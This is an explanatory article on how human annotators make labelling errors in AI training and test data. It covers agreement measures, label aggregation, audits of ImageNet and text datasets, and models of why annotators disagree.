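# Annotator error in AI training data and interface designs that reduce it

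## Human labelling and how its errors are measured

Data annotation is the work of attaching labels to data to train or test a computer system. Annotators may be anonymous online workers, a contractor's staff, a company's own employees or specialists such as doctors. They mark emails as spam, outline tumours in scans and pick the better of two chatbot answers. A system trained on their labels also learns their mistakes, and wrong labels in a test set give a wrong estimate of how well a system works.

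Such mistakes are common even in standard datasets. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) collects published estimates of the share of wrong labels. The estimates are 6.1% for the test portion of CoNLL-2003, which marks names in news text, and 5.8% for the image collection ImageNet. They are higher for TACRED, which records relations between the people and organisations in a sentence (23.9%), and GoEmotions, which labels the emotions in online comments (up to 30%).

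### From guidelines to training data

Suppose a software company wants to find the complaints among its customers' messages. One message reads, "Great, the update deleted my photos again." Each message is an item, a single piece of data to label. Annotators choose from a list called the label set, which here contains "complaint" and "not a complaint". Before labelling starts, the project's managers write guidelines, the rules and examples for choosing labels. These define a complaint as any message that expresses dissatisfaction with the product, whether or not the customer asks for a remedy.

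Klie and colleagues recommend testing the guidelines in a pilot study, with a small team and as many awkward items as possible, because changing a rule late can force annotators to redo finished work. Experts who run the pilot may fill gaps in the rules with knowledge that later annotators lack, so the intended workforce should try the task too. Annotators then do the main work in batches. Managers check each batch and, if its quality falls short, clarify the guidelines, retrain annotators or send the batch back for correction.

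The choice of workforce affects how closely managers can train and supervise annotators. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) draws on a workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg. Crowd workers cost least and can start soonest, but they learn the task from written instructions alone and have little contact with managers. Outside vendors can take on harder or confidential work under closer supervision. Employees suit complex projects and legally restricted data. Paying per item may encourage speed, while a flat rate tied to quality measures may encourage care.

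Three annotators read the message about the photos. Two label it "complaint", and the third takes the word "Great" at face value. The labelling software stores all three labels, and an aggregation rule, here a simple majority, reduces them to one. The message and the label "complaint" enter the training set as a pair. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the model assigns "complaint" a higher probability for this message and, as a result, for similar messages. By then the third annotator's label is lost, unless the project keeps the individual labels, as Klie and colleagues advise.

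### Categories, ratings and preferences

A category, such as "complaint", is the oldest and simplest kind of label. A rating places an item on a scale, and a preference label records which of two items an annotator judged better. Lambert illustrates the difference between ratings and preferences in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models from human feedback, using answers about the capital of France. In the rating example, an annotator gives 4 out of 5 to a sentence naming Paris and the Eiffel Tower. In the preference example, an annotator compares the answer "Paris" with a longer one that includes a date and a landmark, and prefers the longer one.

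Developers began collecting preferences between answers because many qualities, such as tone or clarity, have no correct value to check against, and because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write either. Some projects use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. For its early Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces annotators to lean one way.

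Much of this detail disappears before training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers often reduce each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, and Lambert still describes this as near-universal practice. A slight preference and an overwhelming one then become the same record. Developers use these records to train a reward model, a model that scores answers and whose scores then guide the training of the language model. The usual formula links the scores r(A) and r(B) to the probability that an annotator prefers A:

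P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%. Training widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer, so a reversed preference label raises the score of the worse answer relative to the better one.

### Where language-model developers still use human labels

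Language models now do a good deal of simple labelling. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) traces the shift from large crowds to models on easier tasks, and argues for using limited expert effort on the difficult cases. But developers of the most capable models still pay people for judgements. Anthropic's *System Card*, published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, describes hiring workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and test the model with adversarial prompts.

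Some of this work now goes to highly paid professionals. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and platforms such as Mercor were placing doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers to teach and grade models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported, citing two people who knew of the plan, that Mercor also planned to open an office in Asia to win more clients there, including Chinese model developers.

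Human judgement matters most where no program can check an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that in such fields, preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) are the two dominant forms of supervision after a model's initial training. Mathematics and programming allow more automation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that combined human and machine labelling of preferences, used language models with tools for problems that its annotators lacked the expertise to judge. The project also repeatedly encountered pairs so ambiguous or dependent on context that even trained annotators struggled to say with confidence which answer was better.

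### Gold items and expert review

The most direct test of an annotator uses gold items, whose correct labels the managers already know, usually because experts labelled them beforehand. Managers mix these items into the ordinary work and calculate the share that the annotator labels correctly. They can use the result to retrain an annotator, reject a batch or assign someone to harder work. They can also set a test before the work begins, and this screening can be strict. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), in which 73 people compared pairs of Python programs, accepted only annotators with a 100% passing rate.

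Gold accuracy is only as informative as the gold items. If managers pick clear cases because experts can agree on their labels, the score will overstate every annotator's accuracy on the full dataset. Questions of taste may have no correct answer to score against.

In expert review, experts inspect labels after annotators have made them, mark each one right or wrong, and divide the number of errors by the number of items inspected. A small sample makes this estimate imprecise. If an expert finds 12 errors in 200 items, the estimated error rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to about 10%. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

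An error rate estimated from a sample can be far off. TACRED's makers inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong, but other researchers later checked the entire dataset and put the rate at 23.9%. The small sample alone cannot plausibly explain the gap, although Klie and colleagues present the case as a lesson in sample size. If the true rate were 23.9%, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 errors, give or take 15, and the makers found about 20. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the two groups of reviewers had different ideas of what counts as an error, and a larger sample would fix neither problem.

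### Agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement is popular partly because it requires only that two or more people label the same items, whereas gold items and expert review require someone who knows the answer. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators choose the same label. Its weakness is that people also agree by chance, which happens very often when one label is much more common than the other.

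Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would match if each kept their usual proportion of "yes" and "no" but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance rate, and a negative value means agreement below that rate.

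Two annotators might agree on whether 86 of 100 messages are complaints. If each says "yes" to 50 messages, they would both say "yes" by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the messages and both say "no" on another 25%. Chance agreement is then 0.50, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. If they still agree on 86 messages but each says "yes" to 90, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22.

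| | Each says "yes" 50 times | Each says "yes" 90 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 43 | 83 |
| Both say "no" | 43 | 3 |
| They differ | 14 | 14 |
| Observed agreement | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |

The counts help explain the low figure. Of the 17 messages in the right-hand column that at least one annotator labelled "no", both annotators labelled only 3 "no". They hardly agree about what counts as a "no", which the 86% figure doesn't show.

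On a widely used scale from 1977, 0.72 is "substantial" agreement and 0.22 is "fair". Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary, and advise dataset makers to set a target in advance from a pilot or from earlier work on a similar task. They prefer a more general measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with missing labels, more than two annotators, and ratings. Correlation is a poor substitute for measuring agreement on ratings, because it can be perfect even when two annotators never give the same answer the same score. This happens, for example, if one scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

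Papers often report agreement on preference data only as a percentage. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human annotators chose between "A wins", "B wins" and "tie" on 300 samples and agreed almost 80% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they chose each option. If they used all three equally, chance agreement would be one third and 80% would correspond to a kappa of 0.70. If they almost never chose "tie" and split the rest evenly, chance agreement would be about one half and kappa would be about 0.60.

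Even a high kappa does not show that labels are correct. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, and whose errors are independent, agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), or 68% of the time. Two annotators who misread the guidelines in the same way make the same errors. If both believe that a complaint must ask for a remedy, for example, both wrongly label the message about the deleted photos "not a complaint". If such messages make up a fifth of the data and both annotators label everything else correctly, their accuracy is also 80%, but they agree 100% of the time.

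The language models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among human annotators. This could mean that the models are more accurate, or equally that they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Their agreement with people, which was as high as 90.33%, is better evidence that they track human preferences, though it also would not reveal a bias that the people shared.

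Low agreement is also inconclusive, because annotators may be careless, the item may be ambiguous, or the question may be a matter of opinion. Some statistical models split the variation in labels into such sources.

### Combining several labels

Projects collect several labels per item to measure agreement and to cancel out individual mistakes. Majority vote cancels mistakes well when they are independent. If annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three annotators and 94.2% with five.

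Majority vote weights careless and careful annotators equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical model that weights annotators by their estimated reliability. For each annotator, the method estimates a table of how often that person gives each label when the true label is "complaint" and when it is "not a complaint". Since nobody knows the true labels, the method has to estimate them too. It can start from the majority labels, use them to estimate everyone's error rates, use those rates to work out the most probable label of each item, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

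Suppose the method estimates that one annotator is 95% accurate and two others are 60% accurate, and that both labels are equally common. The first annotator labels a message "complaint" and the other two label it "not a complaint". The probability of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the message is a complaint and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is not. "Complaint" therefore has about an 89% probability of being right, even though two of the three annotators rejected it. The tables also show when an annotator favours one label. If someone calls nearly everything a complaint, the method gives little weight to their "complaint" labels and a lot to their rare "not a complaint" labels.

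Neither majority voting nor weighting annotators by estimated reliability removes an error that most annotators share. If four of five annotators think that a complaint must ask for a remedy, the majority will mislabel every message that complains without asking for one. Weighting can make this worse because it estimates reliability only from the labels. The four annotators agree with one another and get high estimates, while the one who read the rule correctly looks unreliable. Adding annotators with the same misunderstanding only makes the wrong labels look more certain. Detecting the error requires information from outside the group, such as gold items or an expert's review, and even these fail if the experts have misread the rule too. The errors left after aggregation are label noise, the difference between the recorded labels and those that a correct application of the standard would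 give. Some training methods tolerate this noise better than others.

### What dataset makers do in practice

Klie and colleagues also examined how many of these precautions dataset makers take. They gathered 591 papers that introduced text datasets at leading language processing conferences and journals, and recorded the quality measures that each paper mentioned. Of these papers, 314 reported human annotation or validation. Klie and colleagues rated the work in about 25% of those 314 as excellent and in about 45% as good enough. They rated the remaining 30% as subpar, often because the paper barely described the annotation process or left it out.

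About 52% of the papers reported agreement, while 18% estimated an error rate and 9% used gold items. Dataset makers thus relied most on the measure that cannot detect mistakes that annotators share. They also often used it loosely. Roughly half gave an agreement figure without interpreting it, and some called values below 0.3 "reasonable". When they measured agreement on only part of the data, about half the values were based on 200 items or fewer. None gave a confidence interval. Only 22% mentioned a pilot study, and only 18% mentioned training annotators.

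Among papers for which aggregation was relevant, 34% used majority vote, 14% had a skilled annotator settle each label by hand, and 46% did not make their method clear. Only 1% used a probabilistic method like that of Dawid and Skene. One paper reported that majority vote gave better results than such a method, so the low use of probabilistic methods may be partly deliberate.

These percentages reflect only what papers reported, and some teams will have run pilots or trained annotators without mentioning it. But the sample favours popular datasets from selective venues, which probably makes practice look better than it is across the field. The paper's first author did all the coding alone, in several passes that took more than 100 hours, so the review has no agreement figure for its own coding. It also did not test whether papers with better procedures produced better labels.

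The papers date from 2022 or earlier and come mostly from universities. Commercial preference data are harder to inspect. Lambert calls collecting them the most opaque part of a modern language model's training after the initial phase. He says a typical contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides refine the method. Laboratories normally keep their instructions to annotators private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. They remain available because Lambert recovered a copy.

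## How invalid and ill-fitting labels arise

Annotators produce wrong labels for several reasons. They may record a label by accident, combine labels that the rules don't allow together, have no correct label available for the item, or follow guidelines that prescribe the wrong label. A remedy for one cause may not help with another; for example, taking more care reduces accidents but doesn't correct errors that come from the guidelines.

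### Four routes to a wrong label

In a slip of entry, an annotator knows the right label but records a different one. Someone who recognises the message about the deleted photos as a complaint may still click "not a complaint" because the two buttons sit side by side. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) reports apparent slips in data for training language models. Some yes/no labels were reversed, and some multiple-choice questions had options numbered 1 to 4 but a recorded answer of a, b, c or d. The cause is unknown, and a faulty conversion program could produce the same errors.

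Forbidden combinations arise when an item needs several labels. *AutoNLU* (Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues, 2021) describes such a task for a virtual assistant at Facebook. For the request "Play my running playlist", the correct annotation has an intent, "play music", and two slots, which mark "running" as the playlist's name and "playlist" as the type of music. If the rules allowed a playlist name only under "play music", an annotator who chose the intent "set timer" and then marked "running" as a playlist name would have combined two real labels in a way the rules exclude. A program could detect this error by checking the combination against the rules, without interpreting the request, but the same check would miss a wrong label that the rules allow.

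Sometimes the label set has no single right answer. ImageNet assigns each image exactly one of 1,000 classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph labeled "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. ImageNet also has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", although people now use the terms interchangeably. Other images fit no class. In the validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test models, every image in the "canoe" class shows a kayak, and ImageNet has no class for kayaks.

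Guidelines can also prescribe the wrong label. Suppose the software company wants to find every unhappy customer, but its guidelines define a complaint as a message that asks for a remedy. Annotators who apply this rule correctly will all label the message about the photos "not a complaint". Agreement measures and gold items labelled by the same rule will both miss this error, as they would a misreading that everyone shares.

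ImageNet's class for the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, is close to a real example of this. The class name also includes the word "ferret" on its own. Crowd workers only had to confirm that each image showed the named object, so a worker who took the name literally would have accepted domestic ferrets. Kisel and colleagues found that only one of the class's 50 validation images shows a black-footed ferret, while 80% show domestic ferrets.

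### Audits of standard datasets

The best-known count of wrong labels dates from 2021. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to pick out suspicious items, since checking every item by hand would have cost too much. A model estimates the probability of each label for items that it did not see in training. From these probabilities the algorithm estimates how often items of each true class carry each recorded label, and therefore how many labels are wrong in total. It then flags that number of items, starting with those that have the lowest margin:

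margin = probability of the recorded label − probability of the most likely other label

If the recorded label is "tiger" and the model gives "tiger" 10% and "cheetah" 85%, the margin is −0.75, and the image is a strong candidate.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, then reviewed each candidate independently. They chose the recorded label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it. About half of the candidates were wrong by this test, which gave an average error rate of 3.3% across the ten datasets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw. The workers checked only a sample of the candidates from QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the two largest datasets.

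The reviewers' choices also determine how each error is classified. An error is "correctable" if a majority chose the suggested label over the original, "multi-label" if a majority chose both, and "neither" if a majority rejected both. For the remaining errors, no option had a majority.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Correctable | Multi-label | Neither | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2,916 | 49% | 20% | 10% | 21% |
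| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 585 | 54% | 3% | 6% | 36% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 82 | 27% | 15% | 6% | 52% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 725 | 24% | not used | not used | 76% |

Only about half of the errors in ImageNet have a simple correction. In another 20%, two labels fit the image, but the dataset allows only one.

The average of 3.3% is a minimum, because the algorithm misses errors. To find out how many, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review both flagged and unflagged ImageNet images. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' 5. They judged 16% of the unflagged images to be wrongly labelled, which suggests an overall error rate near 20% instead of 6%. But in more than half of those wrongly labelled images, the recorded label fitted and so did another one. If such images count as correct, the estimate falls to about 9%.

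Specialists can find errors that crowd workers would miss. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 wildlife experts to check the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals. The experts found 12.3% of the labels wrong, with rates from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. They also found that 11.5% of the classes had no clear definition and that 11.9% overlapped with another class. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for meerkats and mongooses, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose.

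Luccioni and Rolnick consider inexperience the most likely main cause. The images came from a search engine that relied on photographers' descriptions, and members of the public then confirmed them. Names also misled people. The kit fox is a species, but a "kit" is also a young fox of any species, and 92% of the images in the kit fox class are mislabeled. More than half of the "leaf beetle" images are also mislabeled, and most of those show other beetles sitting on leaves.

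*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), the newest full audit of the validation set, found a similar error rate for ImageNet as a whole. Seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 images and drew a box around each object. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none.

The share of images with several classes depends heavily on the instructions. Estimates from earlier relabelling projects range from 11% to 22%. Volkov and colleagues first had their annotators label every visible object, including some recognisable only from context after zooming in. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. For ImageNetV2, a newer test set that imitates the original, one sample-based estimate was 34.4%. Anzaku,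 Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, gave annotators 20 suggested labels per image and arrived at 47.88%.

Even careful audits disagree about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new relabelling with one from 2020 and calculated error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two agree on 86% of the images, but both accept most labels, so chance would produce about 77% agreement. Cohen's kappa is therefore only about 0.4. The figures imply that at least one relabelling rejects the original label in about 20% of images, while both reject it in only about 6%.

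Wrong labels are much more common among images that are difficult for models. Guo tested 66 image classifiers and found 1,892 images on which none of them matched the label. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% were mislabeled. A developer who collects a model's failures as "hard cases" will therefore also collect many annotation errors.

### Errors that careful annotators make

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, argue that guidelines explain many errors in tasks about a writer's views. In these tasks the label describes the person who wrote a post, for example whether they support legal abortion. Annotators usually see only the one post. Xiao and colleagues collected two more posts by each writer and relabelled samples from three datasets:

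| Task | Posts | Original labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stance (for, against or neither) | 491 | 31.7% |
| Sentiment towards a topic | 120 | 23.3% |
| Hate speech | 76 | 48.7% |

They argue that error rates above 20% probably reflect defective guidelines, since careless annotators would be unlikely to make so many mistakes. Film reviews offer some evidence that a single text may not reveal its writer's opinion. IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' own scores, yet Northcutt and colleagues' workers failed to confirm some of them, and in most of those cases the workers could not agree with one another. Some of those labels may be right and the reviews unclear.

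The claim that the guidelines are at fault is still an inference, because Xiao and colleagues did not test whether careful annotators would make the same errors under the old rules. They also did the relabelling themselves, assumed that a writer's position stays the same across posts, and partly changed the question from what a post expresses to what its writer believes. The hate-speech figure overstates the problem in the full dataset, because the sample contains only posts on which the original annotators disagreed.

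Some of their examples also point to other causes. Annotators labelled many posts with the hashtag #repealthe8th as "against" legal abortion. The hashtag calls for repeal of the Eighth Amendment to the Irish constitution, which restricted abortion, so its users were in favour. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the annotators did not know Irish politics. Better guidelines would help with that only if they explained the hashtag. In the sentiment data, the relabelling changed a news headline about Amazon's Prime Day sale from "negative" to "positive". "Neutral" seems at least as suitable, but the dataset's creators had removed that label.

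### Causes in companies and supply chains

Many causes lie outside the annotator's control. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about labelling for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. They arranged the problems that came up most often into 18 types under three headings:

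| Heading | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Completeness: missing information or cases | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance gaps; missing edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised sensors |
| Accuracy: labels that don't match the scene | Wrong class; badly drawn boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors from human or software bias |
| Consistency: different labels for similar items | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; no knowledge of the purpose; poor hand-offs; limited review and record-keeping; no shared standards; mismatches between sensors |

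The list shows how the four routes begin, although it mixes errors with their causes. A misplaced box is an error in the data, while a missing feedback loop is a reason annotators repeat a mistake. One expert described a label set from the United States that had no category for trams, so annotators elsewhere had no correct label for them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives a related example from KITTI, a driving dataset whose "truck" label includes buses.

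Guidelines can fail by being too long as well as too vague. A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that clients' guidelines often need simplifying and that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand them. Other experts said that a car maker's requirements may pass through several suppliers and reach the annotators incomplete or altered. Annotators who don't know what the data is for then have to guess which pedestrians are "relevant". In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that clients and annotation companies agree in writing on the purpose, the label set and how to treat unusual cases before work begins.

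The interviews can't establish which causes produce the most wrong labels, because Saeeda and colleagues counted how often experts mentioned each problem and did not inspect any labels. They discarded problems with three mentions or fewer.

Good guidelines also go out of date. Sethi and colleagues reported in 2021 that labelling errors were a surprisingly common cause of the virtual assistant's apparent failures, and that the label set often changed faster than the guidelines. Different people usually produced the training labels and the gold labels, which made conflicts more likely. In one example, the request "go to home" had the intent "open resource" in the training data and "open home screen" in the gold data. They don't explain this conflict, but an outdated guideline could produce it. An annotator who correctly followed the old rule would then fail a gold item based on the new one.

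Annotators relabelling ImageNet had the same difficulty. They kept finding cases that the rules did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, and Volkov and colleagues added labels for toys, drawings and reflections partway through. Volkov and colleagues then started a second pass so that annotators could apply the new labels to images they had already finished.

### Errors in instruction-tuning data

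Instruction tuning trains a language model on pairs of an instruction and a desired output, so the output serves as the label. The Donkii project gathered errors from three such datasets, but only Super-Natural Instructions contains naturally occurring errors in data that people assembled. A language model generated Alpaca's examples, and the researchers inserted the errors in P3 themselves.

Contributors to Super-Natural Instructions turned existing datasets into tasks with written instructions. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the first version of each task with the version after peer review. Outputs had changed in 455 of 1,613 tasks. In 17 of these, all the expert annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples contained an error. The count of 17 is a minimum because it excludes errors that the peer reviewers missed and tasks in which errors were less widespread.

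In one paraphrase task, the output was "Yes" for two sentences about different stock indexes, although the instruction required "No" for sentences with different meanings. Other outputs had lost the spaces between words. The researchers observed that errors in datasets of this kind often affect a large proportion of a task's examples. A contributor typically converts a whole dataset with one template, so a single mistake can corrupt thousands of outputs.

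Some instructions have no correct output. One in Alpaca is to sort ten fruits into three categories that it doesn't name. Another is to summarize a newspaper article, but it gives only the article's web address, which is useless to a model that can't browse. Alpaca includes an answer to each anyway, and a model trained on these answers learns to invent missing information when it should ask for it.

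### From test sets to training data

Most of these audits examine test sets, which are smaller than training sets and determine published scores. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about ImageNet's more than one million training images. If the same process produced both sets, the training data probably contains the same kinds of error, but the error rates may differ. ImageNet's makers used a similar procedure for both sets but collected the validation images up to three years after the training images. The training images for "canoe" show mostly canoes, while the validation images show only kayaks.

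Limited direct evidence confirms that ImageNet's training labels have serious faults. Kisel and colleagues ran an image classifier on the training images for "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, and it classified nearly a quarter of them as tigers. They also found that 5,836 training images, less than 1% of the set, have at least one exact copy elsewhere in it, usually under a different class. When copies have different labels, at least one of the labels must be wrong or incomplete. A search for copies can't find errors in the rest of the set, so someone would have to inspect a random sample of the training images to estimate the overall error rate.

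## Why annotators disagree

Two annotators who label the same message differently can both be right, unless the message has a single correct label. Often it does, and one of them has misread it. But people also disagree because a rule is vague, because they hold different values, or because they had no opinion until someone asked for one. Each cause needs its own remedy, and sometimes it is best to keep both labels.

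### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose the software company asks annotators whether each message is a complaint and how polite it is on a scale from 0 to 100. An annotator who skims past the word "deleted" and labels the message about the photos "not a complaint" has made a mistake. The message "I suppose I'll get used to the new menu" is ambiguous because the guidelines don't specify whether such mild dissatisfaction counts. Two annotators who understand a sarcastic message the same way may still score its politeness differently because only one of them minds sarcasm. An annotator who has to score the politeness of "Hello" may choose an arbitrary number, and a different one the following week.

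Even a large group of annotators can split over an ambiguous label. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) asked people in the United States, India and Canada whether labels such as "bird" applied to images, and collected at least 19 judgements for each image-label pair. The annotators reached no clear verdict on 4,104 of 10,668 pairs (38%), including 1,433 of the 2,781 pairs for "bird". The share would be lower in ordinary data, since contestants had picked these images as likely to fool a classifier. Parrish and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to how an image depicts its subject, the annotators' backgrounds and how the task is defined. As in the paper's title, a request to label birds may leave unclear whether a picture of a bird counts.

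More recent work asks how a project can tell which cause it is dealing with. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers who had labelled data, nine of whom had also managed labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

| Source | What has gone wrong | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Retrain, give feedback to or remove annotators |
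| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | Improve the instructions or the label set |
| Impossibility | The item lacks the necessary information | Process the data again or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs or opinions | Improve the instructions or the label set |
| Identity | The label comes from the wrong kind of annotator | Remove those annotators |

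"Identity" covers cases such as AI-generated answers in a study of human preferences, which are a problem even if they match what people would have said. The list has no separate category for answers made up on the spot.

Harvey and colleagues recommend two ways to tell these sources apart. The first is to give annotators some of the same items again later. An annotator who changes their answer probably slipped or had no settled view, but if two annotators each repeat their original answers, their disagreement is stable. The second is to let annotators mark an item as impossible to label. If they mark a message that breaks off mid-sentence this way, better guidelines won't help.

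Repeat labelling, which Harvey and colleagues suggest can separate ambiguity from subjectivity, probably can't do so by itself. Annotators who have settled on different readings of a vague rule will be just as consistent as annotators with different values. Managers would also have to ask annotators for their reasons, or clarify the rule and see whether the disagreement disappears.

Few projects collect repeat labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported measuring whether annotators were consistent over time. One of their interviewees said of the practice, "I don't know that that's ever been done." They also cite a 2025 study of managers who treated low agreement as proof of bad work, rejected the labels and refused to pay for them. If the instructions were vague, the next group of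 annotators would have disagreed too.

The interviews are better evidence of what researchers find difficult than of which remedies work. All ten participants were researchers in North America, and the study did not test whether matching the remedy to the source of disagreement improves labels.

### A model of the observed label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express several of these sources in one equation. They start from a model that survey researchers use for imperfect answers. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next, so the model treats each answer as a true value plus an error. In a survey the true value belongs to the person answering. In labelling it belongs to the item, and Chew and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

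Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yᵢⱼₜ | The label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t | "Not a complaint" |
| μⱼ | The true label of item j | "Complaint" |
| βⱼ | The item's difficulty or ambiguity, which affects everyone | The message is sarcastic |
| ρᵢ | The annotator's lasting tendencies | This annotator often takes sarcasm literally |
| σᵢⱼₜ | Passing circumstances | It is the end of a long shift |

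Categories can't be added, so with categorical labels the sum is a score for the annotator's tendency to choose the correct label. An S-shaped function then converts the score into a probability. With the common logistic function, a score of 2 gives an 88% chance of a correct label. If a hard item lowers the score by 1, the chance falls to 73%. If the annotator's inexperience lowers it by another 1, the chance falls to 50%. The inexperience lowers the chance by 23 percentage points on this hard item, but would lower it by only 15 on an easier item that left the score at 2.

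The equation assumes that each item has one true label. For matters of opinion, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with a separate truth for each annotator:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term, δᵢⱼ, is the stable difference between annotator i's reading of item j and the shared reading. It covers cases such as an annotator who always finds a certain joke rude when the others don't, but not accidental clicks on "rude", which σ covers.

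Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators labeled whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Two months later, the same four people judged whether the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them.

The analysis defined error in two ways: as a departure from the consensus label, and as a label that its own author later rejected. A third model predicted whether one annotator (the judge) would accept a label from another (the labeller) or from themselves. The percentages below divide up only the variation that each model assigns to a named source, and leave out the remaining chance variation:

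| Outcome | Share due to the item | Share due to people | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label departs from the consensus | 80% | 13% (labeller) | 7% (occasion) |
| Author later rejects the label | almost none | almost all (labeller) | not included |
| Judge accepts the label | 40% | 49% (judge), 1% (labeller) | 10% (particular pairing of labeller and judge) |

The choice of standard for judging errors therefore almost reverses the result. Measured against the consensus, the typical error rate was about 18%. It rose to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more prone to error. When annotators judged their own labels, nearly all of the difference came from the annotator rather than the item.

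Annotators had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus on ambiguous items as on clear ones. This partly restates the disagreement, because Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotators' responses. Yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one. The third model only partly supports this. The researchers had said that individual truths should produce large shares for the labeller and for particular pairings, but together these account for only 11%, while the item accounts for 40%. The largest share reflects how readily each judge accepted labels, which could simply be a matter of how strict they were. All the estimates about people rest on four annotators. The test gives evidence that items, people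 and occasions each contribute, but it can't establish their usual proportions.

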